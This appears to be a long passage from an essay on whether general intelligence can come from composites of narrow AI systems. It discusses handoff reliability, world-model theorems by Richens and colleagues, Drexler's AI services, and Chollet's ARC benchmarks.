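The break-even point is as high as $10/16.2$, or about 0.62, because the handoffs first have to make up for the 10 tasks that A and B share. Without that overlap, any $h$ above zero would make the composite superadditive. Every working handoff still raises the composite above the coverage of 70.

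Perfect handoffs ($h = 1$) can't make up for weak parts or a poor router. If each step succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, the total is 79.8, just under the sum. If the steps succeed 90 per cent of the time but the router sends one step in ten to the wrong component, the score is 63 on the single-skill tasks and about 13.1 on the two-skill tasks, for a total of 76.1.

Errors also build up along a chain. The financial report involves about five pieces of work (A's planning, the search, the extraction, the analysis and the summary) and five handoffs, because both the figures and the market news go to D. If each of these ten stages works 90 per cent of the time, the report comes out right about 35 per cent of the time. Bostrom's condition about verification matters here. If a check at every stage caught every error and allowed one retry, each stage would work 99 per cent of the time and the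 report would come out right about 90 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because no check catches everything and a component that fails once may well fail again in the same way.

Besides sometimes failing, a handoff takes money and time. Suppose that the handoffs always work, so a joint attempt at a two-skill task succeeds 81 per cent of the time, and that a user pays $c$ for each attempt. If the task is worth $v$, an attempt is worthwhile when $0.81v > c$. If all 20 tasks are worth £10, none is worth trying at £9 per attempt, but all of them are at £8, which is a small example of hyper-adoption. If the tasks are instead worth £1, £2 and so on up to £20, the same fall in cost raises the number worth trying only from 9 to 11. A sudden rise therefore requires many tasks to become worthwhile at about the same cost, and low costs do not guarantee that.

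The price of a handoff affects generality differently from its reliability. If handoffs fail, the composite can't do the tasks. If they are expensive, it can do them, but nobody will pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues do not separate these effects when they say that high transaction costs would delay general intelligence. Under a definition based only on capabilities, like that of Morris and colleagues, an expensive patchwork may already be general but little used. When a test sets a budget, however, handoffs that use too much of it can also make the composite fail tasks. Under SATzilla's time limit, for example, time spent choosing a solver could leave it too little time to solve some problems.

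A regulator could limit how much a network does by raising its transaction costs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents a tiny tax on each interaction, limiting how often they can call one another, and making requests between some parts of the market pass through a slow, monitored gateway. They acknowledge that such taxes have downsides. In the example with 20 tasks worth £10 each, a tax of 20 pence on a handoff that costs £8 would stop all the joint work.

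### Counting the interfaces

Somebody has to build the connections before any handoff can happen. Suppose that engineers write a separate interface for each pair of components. Each of $n$ components has $n-1$ possible partners, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of interfaces is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If every pair of components needs its own interface, 3 components need 3 interfaces and 30 need 435. With a common protocol, each component needs only one adapter, so 30 components need 30 adapters, while 3 components still need 3.

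This arithmetic gives the patchwork hypothesis some support. Adding a 31st component creates 30 new pairs that could work together, and with a common protocol they need only one new adapter. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, while the work of connecting them grows only in proportion to that number. However, most of the new pairs may be useless, such as a protein-folding model paired with a chess program.

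The protocol doesn't make it easier to choose among the combinations. In a composite of 30 parts, a two-step task could go to any of 870 ordered pairs, and the router still has to find one that works. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction and communication overhead to eventually become a problem as a collective with fixed resources grows, although they think AI agents may handle size better than people do. For example, one AI manager could in principle talk to every member directly, without layers of middle management.

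Science may be a human example of the same problem. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one person claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 because the scientific community could not absorb its own output. He had not published the analysis, and others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The claim is at best weak evidence that adding members can stop helping when the connections between them don't keep up.

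A common format may also fit each pair less well than an interface built for that pair. Every message must be converted twice, from the sender's format to the common one and then to the receiver's. If each conversion preserves what matters with probability $a$, then $h = a^2$, and $h$ reaches the break-even value of 0.62 when $a$ is about 0.79. Ngo contrasts the standardised language that members of a collective would need with the specialised ways of communicating that modules trained together might develop.

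Tomašev and colleagues list as an advantage that agents can be copies of one model, which makes them less likely to work at cross purposes. Copies should also find one another's messages easy to interpret. But the patchwork hypothesis depends on agents with complementary skills, and copies can do the same tasks, so the parts that are easiest to join may add the least to the system's generality.

### What cheaper joining cannot supply

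Even at $h = 1$ the composite fails 13.8 of the 100 tasks on average. Errors within the components' own steps account for 3.8 of these. The other 10 need a skill that no component has, so no protocol will help with them.

Tomašev and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that agents can reframe a task that none of them can do. A component that can only add can multiply by adding repeatedly, if something tells it to. But recognizing that one skill can substitute for another is also a skill, and probably a fairly general one. If the orchestrator supplies it, much of the composite's generality comes from the orchestrator. The other remedies, such as buying an agent that has the missing skill or hiring a person, add a part and don't depend on joining the existing parts better.

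Gharbawi offers examples that seem to show new skills arising from interaction alone. Ants coordinate by leaving chemical trails, and a colony can build and navigate in ways that no single ant can. Intelligent brains are made of neurons that are not intelligent individually. He concedes that his examples of distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence requires, and uses them only to show that the idea is conceivable. One of his AI examples is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which he describes as several specialised agents working together and which mastered the strategy game StarCraft II. This result is remarkable, but it is weak evidence of breadth because it covers only one game.

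Messages that take little compute to send can also fail because the receiver misinterprets them. The Russian word for a bishop in chess, *slon*, also means elephant. A translation system without chess knowledge might send the chess program a message saying there is an elephant on c4. The message would arrive instantly and intact, but the chess program couldn't use it. A protocol that accepts only standard chess notation would at least reject the message, but it wouldn't correct the translation. Other mistakes would pass any format check, such as when Agent C reports revenue in thousands and Agent D reads it as millions.

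Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gave language models two examples in which the minus sign meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested answered 11 instead of 5. When the examples fitted more than one rule, some models answered 23 to 15 − 8 and others answered 70. Chang was testing single models, but the results suggest two ways a handoff between components could go wrong. If one component passes on the question without the examples, the next will probably answer 5. Even if it passes on everything, two receivers may infer different rules.

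Chang concludes that the main obstacle to AGI is a missing layer of coordination. This layer has to connect a request to the right knowledge, check that the reasoning supports the answer, keep track of earlier commitments, and decide when a group of agents should settle, revise or refuse. Each of these tasks adds to the integration cost, and a message protocol does none of them by itself. Chang is writing about language models, which he regards as vast stores of patterns. The layer would have to do more for narrow components, because a chess program has no stored patterns about elephants or Russian.

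Parts may also work against each other. Gharbawi reports the objection that subsystems could develop conflicting goals, and replies that human societies cope with this through shared norms and institutions. The reply is fair for groups of general agents but less convincing for narrow ones, since people can follow norms partly because they understand what the norms are about. To interpret messages correctly, components need some shared understanding of what the messages refer to, and a shared model of the world could provide this.

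## The view that generality needs a shared model of the world

A translator with even a rough model of chess would not have reported an elephant on c4. On the world-model view, failures like this are the main reason a collection of narrow systems is not general, however well each component does its job.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes people using the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict actions and observations together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The mathematical case for the view that generality needs a shared world model uses a narrower definition, in which a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each outcome of each action is.

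### Expert systems and common sense

Expert systems, the narrow AI of the 1980s, consisted mainly of if-then rules that their builders had collected from human specialists for a particular job, such as diagnosing infections. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. Both were enthusiastic about the approach, and Feigenbaum had helped to build one of the first expert systems, but they thought it had two serious limits.

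One was brittleness, meaning that an expert system performs well up to the edge of its knowledge and then fails badly. Their example is a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. People fail more gradually at the edge of their expertise because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general electronics, look for breaks as a plumber looks for leaks, or just switch it off and on.

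The other limit concerns composites directly. Engineers had hoped that hundreds of large expert systems would achieve more connected than separate, but Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that this had not happened. The "glue" between systems had to become larger and more sophisticated as each system's domain grew. They blamed the simplifications that made each system efficient. For example, a factory scheduling program stores only the few facts about time, space and people that scheduling normally needs, while another program stores different facts about them.

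If somebody accidentally drilled a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people would realise that the machine could still cut large parts, though a small one might fall through. A typical scheduling program could not work this out, because its builders gave it only one level of detail. Connecting it to a second program that reasons about metal parts might not help. If the scheduler records each machine only as working or broken, it cannot record that a machine works only for large parts, however reliably the second program sends that message.

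Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that joining many dissimilar expert systems would take nearly all of human common sense, which they estimated at about a million facts, models and rules of thumb. They wanted this knowledge to be locally consistent, which they called coherence, but thought global consistency was unnecessary and probably impossible. They pointed out that physicists made progress for decades with contradictory wave and particle models of light.

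They admitted that they had less hard evidence for the need for breadth than for the need for specialised knowledge, so they called the need for breadth a hypothesis rather than a principle. Lenat had already begun a project that could test it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described software as brittle when it meets problems that its builders did not foresee, and the Cyc project aimed to fix this by supplying the missing common sense. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* estimated that this would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. Roughly a decade later, Lenat (1995), in another article titled *CYC*, reported a person-century of effort, about 100,000 concepts and about a million handwritten axioms.

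According to an unsigned account on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, without the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting. If that is roughly right, it is strong evidence against writing common sense down by hand. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that components need common sense to work together, because a failure to build the foundation doesn't show what a finished one would have supported.

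### Sharing a workspace, or only the world

Joining parts did work on a smaller scale. In a blackboard system, modules read from and add to a common store of information. The best-known early example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s. Some of its modules dealt with sounds, others with words or phrases. Each posted guesses about what the speaker had said, which other modules used to support or reject their own, and none needed a model of the whole problem.

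Unlike programs in an unrelated collection, every module in Hearsay-II could interpret every entry on the blackboard, because all the entries concerned one stretch of speech and the designers had decided beforehand what would count as a word or a phrase. In a domain that small, an agreed vocabulary can largely replace a shared model. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that blackboards could combine small packets of rules into one large expert system, but said that problems began with the attempt to combine the large systems themselves.

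The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought even less sharing was needed. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991) he proposed that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that repeatedly sense and act, without learning explicit representations of the world.

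For a composite, this suggests that the parts could coordinate through their surroundings. A cleaning robot might have one component that drives towards dirt and another that turns away from obstacles, with a fixed rule that the second takes priority. When a chair blocks the way, the second component turns the robot, and the first component's sensors then show the dirt in a different direction. The two components don't need to exchange messages, so the integration overhead is close to zero.

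But sensors measure only the present, so they can't show what would follow from an action the robot hasn't taken yet. In the earlier example of two environments that look identical until after the first move, closer observation would not help. Many tasks are less extreme versions of this, in which a system has to commit to an action based on how likely it is to go well.

Richens and colleagues say that later work has largely supported Brooks. Model-free agents, which learn what to do without an explicit model of the environment, now generalise across many tasks. But there is growing evidence that some of these agents form implicit models during training. Richens and colleagues therefore asked whether an agent could be general without any model of its environment.

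### What an agent's choices reveal

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be.

The agent receives a goal and then chooses actions. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and the *goal depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault, so it should choose whichever is more likely to succeed.

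The *failure rate* $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. On every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. A difficult goal therefore doesn't count against an agent if no other agent could do much better.

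Theorem 1 states that for any agent of this kind with $n > 1$, the agent's behaviour alone determines a world model whose errors satisfy

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an action leads to a particular state half the time ($P = 0.5$) and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound at depth 11 is $\sqrt{0.5/9}$, or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 101 the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success, has the same bound of 0.075 if it maintains that standard up to depth 901.

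The bound is loose for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.015, more than the probability itself, so the agent may behave as though the event never happens.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. For example, a goal might require the agent to try a particular action in a particular state 10 times. If the agent opens with one move, it must get a specified outcome at most $k$ times, and if it opens with another, it must get that outcome more than $k$ times. The first move shows which alternative the agent's policy favours, and a capable agent has to favour the likelier one unless the two are nearly equally likely.

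Suppose the true probability is 0.3. The chance of at most 2 successes in 10 is about 38 per cent, and the chance of at most 3 is about 65 per cent. The best possible agent therefore chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most $k$" from 3 upwards. Switching at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

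Each attempt uses two sub-goals (return to the state and take the action, then get the right kind of outcome), and the opening move adds one more. So $N$ attempts need a depth of $2N+1$, and a depth of 101 corresponds to only 50 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

The procedure uses only the agent's answers and is the same for every architecture. Richens and colleagues conclude that no "model-free path" leads to general agents, because any agent that can handle long goals has learned enough to simulate its environment. The information is present in the agent's behaviour, but they caution that the theorem does not show that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. This is compatible with part of Brooks's position, since a robot's behaviour could encode a map even if the robot had no internal map that an engineer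 could point to.

People sometimes cite the older good regulator theorem for the same conclusion. It comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a regulator's response to each state is fixed. By that standard, a device that responds identically to every state would count as a model.

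### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. This could be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result, Theorem 2, for agents whose goals must all come true immediately after the first action. Even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any probability.

An agent can be perfect at immediate goals just by choosing the best action each time. If every action in an environment has the same effect, any pattern of choices is perfect, whether the desired outcome happens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. An observer who sees only the choices can't rule out either figure. For longer goals with alternatives, choosing well depends on how likely each outcome is, not just on which action is better.

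### Experiments and assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random moves, with ten agents for each amount of training, then applied a simplified version of the procedure using goals of various depths. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked on average. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the mean error only slightly for the least-trained agents, from 0.171 to 0.155, but by more than half for the best-trained agents, from 0.066 to 0.031.

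Each of these agents learned an explicit model from its random moves and planned with it. The extraction procedure used only the resulting choices, so the experiment is good evidence that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour. Only the theorem supports the claim that a model appears in an agent that started without one.

The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can always see the current state and can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent must choose its actions without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirements of full visibility and non-random choices.

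An agent that chooses by tossing a coin reveals nothing about the world, yet on the either-or goals in the proof it always achieves at least half the best possible success. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and shows that any agent that meets this condition encodes a model even if it makes some choices at random, though the guarantee is weaker. The two bounds compare as follows for $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1.

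| Goal depth | Attempts | Richens and colleagues (no randomness) | Cifuentes (randomness allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

The figure of 0.59 is uninformative, since always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At greater depths the two bounds are fairly close.

Cifuentes then shows that the same guarantee holds when the agent sees the world only partly, even if every state looks the same to it. He calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that the goals are defined by the real states, which the agent can't see, so it can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. The goals also have no deadline, so the agent's only real decision is its first move. After that it can wander at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action the required number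 of times. If the goals were defined by what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, which is a serious restriction because most real tasks have deadlines.

His other improvement is to simplify the goals. In the example with 10 attempts, any of 176 sequences of successes and failures satisfies "at most 3 successes". Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, such as one success against several failures in a row. If the true probability of success is 0.3, the best possible agent prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices alone show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent therefore needs much less generality than the original theorem assumed before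 its behaviour reveals a model.

Both theorems concern new goals in a familiar environment, but generality in the full sense also includes situations nobody built the system for. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect. For example, a room's temperature and its thermometer's reading go up together, and an agent can predict both without information about which causes the other. It needs that information to predict that putting ice on the thermometer will lower the reading but barely change the room's temperature.

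### Where a composite could keep its model

Richens and colleagues write about single agents, so applying their theorem to composites is an inference from their work. This is a small step, because the theorem, like Legg and Hutter's measure, sets no conditions on an agent's internal structure. If a composite achieves deep goals with a limited failure rate, its behaviour as a whole must encode a model of its environment. The theorem doesn't determine where in the composite this model is, and no single component has to contain all of it.

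Suppose the maintenance robot has one component for repairs and another for navigating the building. The repair component's behaviour encodes how machines respond to tools, and the navigator's encodes which corridors lead where. Running the extraction procedure on the whole robot would recover both sets of probabilities, even though neither component contains the other's.

Some components may encode no probabilities. By Theorem 2, a component that only ever takes the best next step, such as turning a bolt or entering the next room, can do its job perfectly without them. If all the components are like this and the composite still achieves deep goals, the world model must be in the router or in a memory that the router consults. Tomašev and colleagues' financial-report example has roughly this structure, with an orchestrator that plans and specialists that carry out steps.

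Either-or goals test the router in particular, because in a composite the router usually makes the first choice. If the repair component would succeed 60 per cent of the time today and the navigator would find an engineer 80 per cent of the time, a router that always tries the repair first achieves only three quarters of the best possible success, a failure rate of 0.25. A router that always prefers the engineer would do well today but badly on a day when the engineers are out. The router therefore has to compare the two chances, which a fixed priority rule like the cleaning robot's does not do.

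The router could get these chances from the components, but then their estimates must be on the same scale. If the repair component reports 90 per cent when its true chance is 60, the router may choose it over a component with a better chance, even though both do their own work as well as before. SATzilla's router avoided this by predicting each solver's performance itself, which works when new problems resemble old ones.

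The theorem does not support the strong form of the world-model view, which holds that a general composite needs one model shared by all its components. In a finite environment with a limited goal depth, a builder could in principle divide the goals among components in any way and store the right responses to each goal in the component responsible for it. The composite would achieve every goal, but its world model would exist only in the components taken together.

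However, a composite with a separate component for every goal would be impractically large. The test environment of Richens and colleagues had 100 combinations of state and action, and the target of a sub-goal can be any set of these. That gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible targets for one-step goals alone. A complete model of the same environment is a table of 2,000 numbers, which a planner can use for any goal. This is a strong argument against pursuing generality only by adding components, and for models that components can reuse. It supports using several such models as much as using one.

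The weak claim is that the components need partial models that agree with one another. Zhu allows for this, noting that different models may represent different components of the world at different levels of abstraction. The theorem also implies some agreement. Suppose two components each handle a full set of the proof's goals about the same action, and both meet the standard at depth 101. If the true probability is 0.5, each component's estimate must be within 0.075 of it, so the two estimates can differ by at most 0.15. This agreement needs no coordination, because both components are tracking the same world. The theorem doesn't guarantee it for components that handle easier goals.

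Agreement matters most where one component's work ends and another's begins. Suppose the robot has to fetch a tool and then make a repair. The navigator succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the repair succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the tool in hand. The router can multiply these to get 72 per cent only if both components define "fetched" the same way. If the navigator counts reaching the storeroom as success, the figure is wrong and so is any choice based on it. Groups of agents have the same problem when they understand a shared task differently. The components need something close to Lenat and Feigenbaum's coherence, which is agreement at the points of contact with freedom to differ elsewhere.

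Components don't need a shared model of domains that don't affect each other. A chess game with 1,000 possible positions and a document with 1,000 possible drafts make a million combinations, but if the game and the document never affect each other, two separate tables of 1,000 states each describe everything. This fits Drexler's observation that organic chemistry and customer relations have little to do with each other. The Russian chess manual is different because the translator's output becomes the chess program's input.

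Richens and colleagues also note that an agent can learn a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly, so giving a collection of narrow systems a shared model would not automatically make the collection general. The theorem does not cover learning, including whether one component could reuse a skill that another had acquired. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, so it does not cover keeping the model up to date. If the factory replaces its machines, the repair component's model becomes wrong, and either something inside the composite has to relearn it or somebody outside has to install a new component.

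## The view that generality belongs to whatever builds the parts

When the factory replaces its machines, somebody has to update the repair component. If an engineer does it, the robot can handle the change, but the engineer did the adapting. On the builder view, most collections of narrow systems work like this, and their apparent generality belongs to the people, company or learning algorithm that keeps making new parts for them.

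### Buying skill

Chollet's point that developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or training data is also a reason to credit the builder. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and writes the method as a program. The program will answer those questions correctly, but the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans did much the same with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests.

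OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, became good enough to beat top human players by training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Such victories look more impressive than they are because people judge them as they would a human player's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that also serve for other subjects. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a machine whose skill came from its designers. Chollet describes the mistake as confusing a process with the artifact it produces.

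His argument directly challenges the coverage view. Developers who have the list of 100 tasks can gain skill at them one at a time by adding a component for each. Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, and he calls success on them developer-aware generalisation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition that uses his puzzles, keeps the same standard. It describes AGI as a system that can efficiently learn skills that nobody explicitly designed or trained it for.

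Suppose customers of the package behind the menu start asking for weather forecasts. Engineers collect weather records, train a forecasting component and add it to the menu. The component can forecast days that neither it nor the engineers have seen, which Chollet calls local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a known task. But the package did not acquire the skill itself, and engineers would have to extend it again if customers asked for recipes. Chollet defines broad generalisation as handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, and extreme generalisation as handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. When engineers extend a composite by hand, every component can be good at local generalisation while the composite has no broad or extreme generalisation.

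### The service that creates services

Drexler accepts that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He denies that this ability has to be in a single agent, or in every part of a collection. He says that developing a capability just means making a system that provides it, and that the system that makes it need not change. People find this hard to see because human brains learn by changing themselves. Learning to program therefore seems quite different from programming a machine, although in software both are ways of producing a new capability.

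He adds that people learn as they perform, but the two can be separated in AI systems. A composite can therefore have some parts that only perform and others that only develop new parts. The development can be shared among several services rather than done by a single builder, and Drexler describes these services as together supplying "a pool of functionality". For the weather forecasts, one service might discuss with customers what they want, another might design the forecasting component, and others might implement and optimise it. Adversarial services would look for its faults, and a testing service would check it before release and keep upgrading it from experience.

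The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this argument briefly in a 2019 summary of Drexler's report. Creating a new service is a task, and if one service could do it, by training a new system or combining existing ones, the collection as a whole could perform any task and would be generally intelligent.

Whether the collection can do any task depends on how good the builder is. A service-building service that can train only image classifiers adds just image classification to the collection's coverage. In Shah's account, AI researchers consider a problem, define a space of possible solutions, state an objective and run an optimisation method. When he wrote, people did all of these steps, and he expected AI to take them over. Choosing the objective is probably the hardest step to automate for a task that nobody foresaw, because the builder has to work out what would count as success.

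In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked Shah how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little training data, and past technologies may be a poor guide to new ones, so a narrow system could easily miss unprecedented consequences. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how developers would implement such services and was extrapolating from the way AI had been taking on increasingly complex tasks.

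His reply shows that Drexler's argument is incomplete but doesn't refute it. The builder must be able to make components for tasks outside its makers' experience, and a builder that can do that already has much of the generality in question.

### Ngo's comments

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) makes a similar objection on grounds of efficiency. He thought that AI services would be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But people use mostly the same faculties for most of their tasks. If many services also need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to put those faculties in one system. It would be even more efficient if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo says such a system would be the kind of AGI that Drexler's account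 was meant to replace. He concludes that meta-learning, or learning how to learn, "doesn't fit naturally" into the services picture.

He makes a related point about combining existing services. Getting separate modules to perform well on a new task is hard and requires a broad understanding of the world, so whatever oversees the modules must have that understanding. His example is writing the comments themselves. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

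Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of narrower services too, in which case the real disagreement is about how well such a design would compete with a unified one. He also warns against defining "service" too broadly. If a service is anything that does useful computation, each lobe of the human brain is a service, and a single person is a collection of them. Drexler's claim is interesting only if each service performs a specific, known task.

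### The same measure with a different boundary

Chollet and Drexler thus agree that generality means being able to take on new tasks, and neither would call the package behind the menu general. Chollet formally describes an intelligent system as a program that learns from feedback and produces separate skill programs, which do the tasks. This resembles Drexler's builder. The two views differ on whether the builder is part of the system.

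Chollet distinguishes developer-aware generalisation from system-centric generalisation, which requires only that a situation be new to the system. He notes that the two are equivalent if the developer counts as part of the system. He also says that companies, markets and science fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, though people seldom call them intelligent. So the company that sells the package, including its engineers, can be general even though the package is not.

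The example of 100 tasks shows how much depends on the boundary. The composite covers 70 tasks, and no component can do 10 of the remaining single-skill tasks. Suppose that three composites fill this gap in different ways:

- The part-buying composite gets a new component for each task from engineers outside it, who need 1,000 training examples per task.
- The learning composite contains a component that can learn any single-skill task from 100 examples.
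- The building composite contains a builder that can turn 100 examples into a separate new component, which does not learn anything afterwards.

All three end up covering 80 tasks, and the 20 two-skill tasks still depend on handoffs. But the composite that bought its parts used 10,000 examples, while the other two used 1,000 each, making them ten times as efficient in their use of experience.

Now suppose the testers add 100 new single-skill tasks that none of the existing components can do, and supply another 10,000 examples. The table includes a composite whose builders stop work after the first 80 tasks.

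| Composite | Examples per new task | New tasks learned | Coverage of the 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, with no builder | – | 0 | 40% |
| Part-buying | 1,000 | 10 | 45% |
| Learning | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Building | 100 | 100 | 90% |

All four systems scored the same on the original task list. The resources each system needs to take on a new task predict how it will do on the longer list, but its current breadth does not. The result is the same whether one component learns every task or a builder makes a new component for each. But if the system boundary excludes the builder, the composite that builds components becomes the finished composite in the top row.

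Counting examples leaves out built-in knowledge. Chollet's formula includes it by dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose the composite that buys its parts needs 1,000 examples, which amount to an experience of 0.5, and the one that builds them needs 100, which amount to 0.05. If generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and priors are 0.1 for both, the buyer scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and the builder scores 0.6/0.15 = 4, a fourfold advantage. If the builder needs few examples only because its makers gave it priors of 0.55, it also scores 0.6/0.6 = 1 and has no advantage. In practice it would probably score even lower, because more built-in knowledge usually leaves less generalising to do.

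Including the builder therefore adds its knowledge to the composite's priors, as well as its abilities to the composite. If the builder is a team of engineers, the priors include everything relevant the engineers have learned. Chollet admits that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and asking which needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill.

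The slower builder could still be the better business if its copies pool their experience. Drexler points out that AI systems can do this and then pass on what they learn as a download. If 50 copies of the part-buying composite share the 1,000 examples, each has to collect only 20. Pooling helps when many customers have the same problem, but a builder that needs 1,000 examples may never get them at the one factory with an unusual machine.

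### Finished systems and learning within a session

Developers usually train a neural network and then fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In Chollet's vocabulary, the finished network is only a skill program, like the package's translator. The builder view therefore appears to have the awkward consequence that a language model with fixed weights has no generality of its own, however many subjects it can discuss.

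But a system can learn without changing its weights. In a language model, the text of the current session could serve as the internal state that Chollet's learner needs, and each new message could update it. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, corrects the model's first few moves and then finds that it plays properly, the model has acquired a skill during the session.

Evidence for this reply comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles Chollet published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes earlier language models as storing small programs and retrieving the one that fits the prompt. These models had many skills but could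 not combine them into new ones, and the score rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024.

OpenAI's o3, which appears to search through many possible chains of reasoning while it works on a puzzle, scored 75.7 per cent on 100 tasks that the organisers had kept private, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 per cent at about $4,560 per puzzle. A person costs about $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and attributed it to o3's ability to recombine what it knew while solving a puzzle. In an article in The Decoder, Chollet describes 2024 as a turning point, when research began to shift from models that stay static in use to models that adapt.

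OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that practice, so some of the score may reflect skill gained from practice rather than an ability to adapt. ARC Prize also noted that o3 relied on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, and could not teach itself to reason this way as AlphaZero taught itself board games. On the builder view, some of the credit for o3's ability to adapt can therefore go to the experts. But neither the experts nor o3 had seen the private puzzles, so o3 still showed a good deal of the developer-aware generalisation that Chollet asks for.

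ARC-AGI-3, a later test, depends even more on learning within a session. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the test-taker is placed in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to explore, work out the rules from sparse feedback, and use what it learns on one level in the next.

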